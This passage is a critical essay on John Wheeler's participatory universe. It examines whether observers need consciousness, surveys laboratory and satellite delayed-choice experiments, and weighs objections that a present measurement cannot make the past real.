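Gardner's review treats only conscious beings as observers. He writes that for Wheeler no universe exists in a strong sense unless it contains conscious observers, and he asks how much consciousness is enough. Einstein had said he couldn't believe that the moon's reality depends on a mouse observing it. Gardner adds that if a mouse is enough, he sees no reason why a bee should not be. He also wonders whether Schrödinger's cat could end the regress itself if the mechanism only cut off its leg. The science journalist Horgan,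 in *Physicist John Wheeler and the “It from Bit”*, likewise moves from the act of observation to "thus consciousness itself".

Wheeler had once held such a view. In a paper for a conference in May 1974, quoted by Jaeger, he wrote that the pulse of a Geiger counter or the blackening of a silver salt is guaranteed to be indelible only when it has "registered in the consciousness of the observer". He reasoned that even nuclear fission is reversible in principle, since with suitable mirrors one could send all the fragments and radiation back and undo it.

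In *Law Without Law* Wheeler took the opposite position. He warned on p. 196 that consciousness "has nothing whatsoever to do with the quantum process". On p. 207 he sided with Bohr's idea of registration against Wigner's view that an observation has to enter a consciousness. He also denied that a brain and a computer differ in principle.

In a later discussion, in 1985, he said that he "would not like to put stress on consciousness", though he called it "a significant element in this story". He was willing to count animals with very primitive brains as observers, and he found it hard to draw the line between living and inanimate things. By the late 1990s he no longer required an observer to be alive. He wrote that even "a piece of mica" can complete a measurement, because mica can preserve a record. O'Grady (2025) uses "observer" in this minimal sense.

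Barrow and Tipler (p. 466) correctly describe Wheeler's view of what completes a measurement from *Law Without Law* onward, while Gardner describes an earlier view, which Wheeler had abandoned. Jaeger dates Wheeler's retreat from consciousness to the 1990s. That date fits Wheeler's remarks about life and communication better than his account of registration, which did not rely on minds even before the 1990s.

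### Mica, minds and meaning

The minimal observer spares Wheeler from having to decide whether a mouse or a bee can observe, but it removes the anthropic conclusion. Particles leave lasting tracks in mica whether or not anything is alive. If such tracks count as observations, a stone could replace the eye in Wheeler's drawing, and a universe of rocks and radiation could register its own quantum events and close the circuit without ever producing life. Some of the argument about size would survive, because the silicon and oxygen in mica also come from stars, so a universe with minerals must be old and large. But it would not need carbon chemistry or evolution.

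If observers must have minds, the anthropic conclusion follows more easily, but Wheeler would be breaking his own rule that consciousness plays no part in the quantum process. He would also face Wigner's difficulties about where consciousness begins and why different minds agree.

Wheeler tried to avoid both results by separating registration from meaning. A device completes the quantum event, and communicators then use the record to establish meaning. Following the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal, he defined meaning as the joint product of all the evidence available to those who communicate. In "How Come the Quantum?" he gave the example of a zinc sulfide crystal on the far side of the moon. A proton from space strikes it and ten million photons come out. The amplification is as irreversible as anyone could require, but the light disappears into space and nobody uses it. Wheeler argued that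 any such record may later be erased, and that a quantum event has no "special status" unless someone uses it to establish meaning.

However, the possibility of erasure is no reason to favor communicators. Jaeger points out that meaning can also be lost when the brains of the people who share it decay. Written records can be destroyed too, as when a library burns. If an event counts only once its record is safe from erasure, no human observation qualifies either.

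The meaning of "special status" also matters. If it only means that nobody learns anything from an unused event, Wheeler is right, but a universe without communicators could still exist and have a history, so the constants of physics would not have to allow life. If it means that the unused event is not fully real, communicators have the role that Wigner gave to consciousness, and Wheeler needs a reason to think that the crystal's flash lacks something until someone reports it. Quantum mechanics doesn't provide one, because the probabilities are the same whether or not anyone later reads the record. The physicist Rolf Landauer, whose work Wheeler often cited, disagreed with him on this point. In a comment that Jaeger quotes, Landauer wrote that measurement "does not require intelligent beings", because the environment is always measuring things.

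Wheeler could still reply that communicators need not be conscious. He named a computer, alongside a person and an animal, as something that might take the first step from a measurement to its meaning, and in his later work he said we may have to widen what we mean by a "who". A universe would then have to produce systems that exchange and use evidence. This version keeps his rule about consciousness and still excludes a universe of bare rock. But it adds a requirement that comes from neither delayed choice nor Bohr's account of registration, and it needs a criterion for communication. Two detectors that exchange signals over a cable might qualify. Wheeler gave no rule for such cases, and in 1986 he listed how to quantify meaning among the questions still open in his model.

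## Whether a measurement today can make the past real

Whatever counts as an observer, Wheeler's circuit closes only if an observation made now in some sense helps bring events long before it into being. This can mean three different things.

### What Wheeler claimed about the past

On the causal reading, tonight's telescope setting changes how the light passed the galaxy billions of years ago. This would be retrocausality, in which a later event influences an earlier one. On the indefinite-past reading, there is no fact about how the light passed the galaxy until a counter fires, and the firing gives that part of the past whatever definite character it has. On the modest reading, the setting only limits what we are entitled to say about the light.

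Wheeler rejected the causal reading in his 1978 paper on delayed choice. Catani, Leifer and colleagues (2021), in *Why interference phenomena do not capture the essence of quantum theory*, quote a passage in which he asks whether present choice influences past dynamics, or whether physicists should just calculate and ask no questions. He answers "Neither". He therefore wanted to say more than the modest reading allows, but his wording varied:

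| Reading | Wheeler's words | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | All that has happened "is influenced by choices made in the present" | Wheeler, *Law Without Law* |
| Causal | What happens now "perhaps even determines" what happened then | 1998 autobiography, in Jaeger |
| Indefinite past | The past "has no existence except as it is recorded in the present" | 1978 paper, in Catani and colleagues |
| Modest | Observers help build the past in a "carefully restricted sense" | "Frontiers of Time", in Jaeger |

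In "Frontiers of Time", Wheeler also came closest to describing a mechanism. He considered a theory in which electric charges act on one another both forward and backward in time. If there is enough matter to absorb all radiation, the backward effects are no longer observable and ordinary causality emerges. Wheeler concluded that our apparent inability to influence the past does not rule out the possibility that the present directly helps bring about "that which we call the past". He added that he was not proposing this as the actual mechanism, and that physics was not yet ready for the question.

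The astronomer's choice sends no signal into the past. An observer beside the galaxy would find the same probabilities whatever the astronomer chose later, because the wave function of the light in flight does not depend on that choice.

### Delayed choice in the laboratory and in space

Early delayed-choice experiments did not combine single photons with a choice that no signal could link to the photon's entry into the apparatus. In 2007 Jacques, Wu and colleagues reported one that did, in *Experimental realization of Wheeler's delayed-choice GedankenExperiment*. According to *Simulating Quantum Physics Experiments One Event at a Time* (2026), physicists widely consider it the first "clean" laboratory version.

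A defect in a diamond nanocrystal emitted the photons one at a time. A beam splitter sent the two polarization components of each photon along separate paths through a 48-meter interferometer. The paths overlapped at the far end, but their polarizations still distinguished them. An electro-optic modulator, whose effect on polarization depends on the applied voltage, served as Wheeler's movable mirror. Each path led to its own detector when the voltage was off, but turning it on mixed the two components so that they interfered.

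A random number generator near the exit chose the voltage for each photon at the moment the photon left the source. A light signal from the generator toward the entrance would have met the photon about halfway, so nothing limited to the speed of light could have carried the choice to the entrance in time. In relativity, two events separated in this way have no fixed order, and observers moving relative to each other can disagree about whether the choice or the photon's entry came first.

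With the voltage off, each detector received half the photons, and the error in identifying the path was below 1%. With the voltage on, the interference had a visibility of 94%. Visibility is the difference between the highest and lowest counts divided by their sum, so at the best setting about 3% of the photons still reached the detector that should have received none.

*Extending Wheeler's delayed-choice experiment to Space* (Vedovato, Agnesi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with laser pulses reflected from two satellites, Beacon-C and Starlette, between 1,264 and 1,771 kilometers away. At an observatory in Matera, Italy, an interferometer split each pulse into two parts with perpendicular polarizations, one 3.5 nanoseconds behind the other. The two "paths" were therefore positions about a meter apart in the same beam. The telescope received only about two returning photons per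 thousand pulses.

While the light was on its way back from the satellite, a random number generator set a switchable plate in front of the interferometer. In one setting, each part of the pulse went back through the arm it had not used on the way out, which evened out the delays, so the parts arrived together and interfered. In the other setting, each part used the same arm again, so a photon arrived either early or late, and its arrival time showed which path it had taken.

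The timing gave conclusive path information for 91% of the photons from Beacon-C and 95% from Starlette. If the photons had behaved as classical particles at least 91% of the time, the visibility in the other setting could have been at most 9%. Vedovato and colleagues measured 41% and 40%, with an uncertainty of 4 percentage points, at least eight standard deviations above that limit. Preliminary runs with the plate fixed in advance gave a compatible visibility, so delaying the choice made no detectable difference.

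*Experimental realization of Wheeler's delayed-choice experiment with dual selections* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) extended the choice to the first half-silvered mirror. The experimenters used pairs of entangled photons, whose measurement results are correlated. One photon went through the apparatus, and its partner reached a detector about 11.5 nanoseconds later. Depending on how they measured the partner's polarization, the results for the first photon were as if the first mirror had been absent or present. Interference appeared only when both mirrors were in effect present, with a visibility of up to 97.4%.

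The formulas for this experiment show why the later measurement sends nothing back. With both mirrors in effect present, the probability of a click at one detector depends on the partner's result:

- partner gives "+": (1 + cos φ)/4
- partner gives "−": (1 − cos φ)/4

The two results are equally likely, and the average is 1/4 whatever the phase φ. The average is also 1/4 if the experimenters measure the partner the other way, so the first photon's record has no trace of the later choice. The interference appears only when the experimenters sort the records by the partner's results.

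### Why the results do not decide between the readings

These experiments rule out photons that behave as purely classical particles. They also rule out the idea that an ordinary signal about the coming measurement influences each photon at the entrance. They can't distinguish between the three readings, because the main interpretations of quantum mechanics predict the same counts and differ only about what happened before the detector clicked.

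*Taming the Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser* (Fankhauser, 2018) shows that a related experiment with photon pairs can be explained without any influence backward in time. In de Broglie–Bohm theory, a particle always takes one path, whether or not anyone registers it, and is guided by a wave that takes both. In a collapse interpretation, the first detection collapses the pair's shared wave function, which affects what the other photon can do. The many-worlds interpretation makes the same predictions. Some physicists and philosophers read delayed choice as evidence of retrocausality, but they accept the same detection counts, so even a successful quasar experiment would not rule out any of these accounts.

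### Whether the first mirror sorts the photons

Ellerman (2011), in *A Very Common Fallacy in Quantum Mechanics*, traces the appearance of backward causation to a mistake about the first half-silvered mirror. When detector 1 clicks, people infer that this mirror had already sent the photon along path A, so a late decision about the second mirror seems to change what the first one did.

Ellerman calls it the separation fallacy to think that the first mirror sends the photon down one path. The mirror only creates a superposition, a combination of both possibilities, and collapse happens at the detectors. Only the part of the wave on path A can reach detector 1, but a click there does not show that the photon was on path A all along.

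His clearest evidence comes from calcite crystals. A calcite crystal splits light polarized at 45 degrees into vertically and horizontally polarized beams, and a detector in either beam finds only that beam's polarization. A second crystal that reverses the first and reunites the beams restores the original 45-degree polarization. That polarization would be lost if the first crystal had already made every photon either vertical or horizontal.

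Ellerman accuses Wheeler of the fallacy because Wheeler wrote in 1978 that a click signals which slit the photon came from. The accusation fits that sentence but is less fair to Wheeler's overall view, since he also insisted that the photon has no route before registration. Ellerman's argument is still a problem for the indefinite-past reading. If the photon really is in a superposition in flight, it had a definite state as it passed the galaxy, though not a definite route. The counter then changes the photon's present state but not its earlier one.

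Waaijer and van Neerven (2024), in *Delayed Choice Experiments*, reach a similar result by calculation. They treat the random number generator as a second quantum system with the states "on" and "off", and represent each step by an operation. Let B stand for the first half-silvered mirror, M for the ordinary mirrors, G for the generator, and R for the second half-silvered mirror, which acts only if the generator is "on". Reading from right to left, the order of events is:

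- delayed choice: R · G · M · B
- choice made in advance: R · M · B · G

B and M act only on the photon and G acts only on the generator, so moving G to the start gives exactly the same final state. In both sequences, each step depends only on what came before it. Waaijer and van Neerven conclude that, as far as predictions go, the experiment contains no "delayed" choice.

They describe Wheeler as a believer in retrocausality, overlooking his denial in 1978. Their calculation removes the reason for introducing backward influences here, but it doesn't prove that retrocausality is false, since a theory with such influences could give the same final state.

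### A model in which the past is real

Catani and colleagues go further and construct a theory in which the photon's past is fully definite. In their toy field theory, each path always has two properties: an occupation number, which records whether the photon is there, and a phase, which can take only two values. An observer can never know both at once. Three rules are enough:

- A half-silvered mirror exchanges the information about the path with the relative phase of the two paths.
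- A detector on a path shows whether that path is occupied.
- The same detector randomizes the phase of its path, even if it finds no photon there.

Suppose an experimenter sends in a photon from a known side. After the first mirror, the photon is on one of the two paths. The experimenter knows its relative phase but not which path it is on. If the experimenter leaves the paths alone, the phase determines which way the photon exits the second mirror, so it always reaches the same detector, which reproduces interference. If the experimenter puts a detector on one path at the last moment, the detector reveals which path the photon was already on. It also randomizes the phase, so the photon is equally likely to leave by either exit. The experimenter's choice determines what can be learned about the past, but it disturbs only what happens afterward.

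This is a counterexample to the claim that delayed choice forces us to give up a real past. Catani and colleagues don't offer it as a rival to quantum mechanics, because it can't reproduce all quantum predictions. For instance, some experiments with two overlapping interferometers can't be explained by purely local causes. Someone who believes in a real past must therefore accept something else strange, such as the instantaneous influences of de Broglie–Bohm theory. But a case for Wheeler's view would have to start from the overlapping-interferometer experiments, since delayed choice alone doesn't support it.

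### Knowledge of the past and its existence

Jaeger's main objection is that Wheeler failed to separate what exists from what people know about it. A measurement can make a property such as a photon's polarization definite, but it doesn't bring the measured thing into existence. Wheeler described how a physicist could determine the strength of a magnetic field from many yes-or-no detector results, and said these results "define" the field. Jaeger replies that the field was already there. He compares this to a historian learning the color of Caesar's clothes from an old book, which had no effect on the color.

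Jaeger allows one exception, which is that a measurement could settle whether a photon exists. Physicists treat photons as excitations of a field, and the number of photons may be indefinite until someone measures it. The measurement would still not create the field, the detector or the galaxy that the light passed.

Wheeler could answer that Caesar's clothes are the wrong kind of example, since he had conceded that observation hardly affects anything involving as many quanta as a falling tree. But this answer weakens his claim about the big bang. The expansion of the universe, the production of helium and the average temperature of the relic radiation all involve far more quanta than a falling tree. By Wheeler's standard, an astronomer's choice makes no difference to them. It affects only what anyone can say about the individual photons that reach the telescope.

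The small variations in density that later grew into galaxies are a harder case, because the leading theory traces them to quantum fluctuations. O'Grady, in *Extending Wheeler's Participatory Universe*, describes the usual view that by the time the relic radiation was released, interactions with the surroundings had made interference between the alternative histories negligible and had left many copies of the information about them. This process, called decoherence, does not by itself explain why one history occurred and not another. An act of registration might fill that gap, but nothing in the physics suggests that the act had to be a telescope observation 13.8 billion years later.

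### The circularity objection

Even without these difficulties, the circuit seems to require observers before there can be any:

1. The past becomes definite only when observers register it.
2. Observers can arise only from a definite past, which includes stars, a planet and a line of ancestors.
3. The past therefore can't become definite without observers, and observers can't arise until it is definite.

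On the causal reading, the circuit is a loop in time in which the past produces observers and their actions produce the past. Such a loop can be consistent if all its parts fit together, but nothing causes the loop as a whole. It therefore leaves unexplained how a universe could come from nothing, which Wheeler wanted to explain.

The objection is most serious for the indefinite-past reading, because an observer with no definite history is not there to register anything. Replacing the observer with a piece of mica doesn't help, because the mica also needs a history. Jaeger asks how the universe's first "bit" could arise if there was nothing to carry the signal.

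Wheeler's other way out was to deny that the process happens in time. In his autobiography he wrote that the history of the universe is not "one thing happening after another" but a totality. Neither side then has to come first, though each still depends on the other. Many imaginary universes could support themselves this way, and Wheeler gave no rule for why one of them exists. He could also apply his concession about the tree to stars, planets and ancestors. That would make the second premise harmless, but observers would then play no part in the past that produced them.

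The modest reading is not circular. Observers need a past that happened, and they need records to describe it. Similarly, a person has to be born before she can read her birth certificate, but the certificate did not cause the birth. This reading avoids the objection by dropping the claim that observers make the universe real.

### Participation without a backward path

The physicist Christopher Fuchs, a founder of QBism, keeps Wheeler's idea that measurement creates something new. QBism interprets a wave function as one person's expectations about the results of their own actions. *On Participatory Realism* (2016) uses "participatory realism" for a family of views, including Wheeler's and Fuchs's, which accept that there is a real world but hold that no description from the outside can capture all of it. For a QBist, a measurement result comes into being only when the person acts. The result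 is an event in the present, so measurement can create something new without affecting the big bang. A delayed choice changes what the experimenter should expect, but it need not change the light's earlier journey.

O'Grady keeps the backward path and looks for its traces in the cosmic microwave background. Some of the largest patterns in this radiation appear to line up with the solar system, which would be a strange coincidence for light released long before the Sun formed. The variations across the largest angles are also weaker than expected, and the solar system's motion inferred from the radiation disagrees with its motion inferred from distant matter. O'Grady suggests that detectors take part in the "release histories" of the photons they register, and so skew the measured background toward the observer's state and motion. He presents this as an exploratory proposal and says the alignments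 still need confirmation.

To allow for the idea, he denies that decoherence counts as measurement, even when it leaves records in the environment. This fits poorly with his minimal sense of "observer", which covers anything that can keep a record. Delayed-choice experiments also support the proposal less than he suggests. In the satellite experiment, the delayed-choice runs showed interference compatible with that in the runs where the setting was fixed in advance, and standard quantum mechanics predicts no difference. If a detector made the pattern of the sky conform to the detector, that would therefore be a new physical effect.

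The proposal suggests a test. If the pattern depends on the observer's state and motion, a detector far outside the solar system and moving differently should find a different alignment, even after correcting for the known effects of motion on light. The three satellites that mapped the whole cosmic microwave background, COBE, WMAP and Planck, all worked within about 1.5 million kilometers of the Earth.
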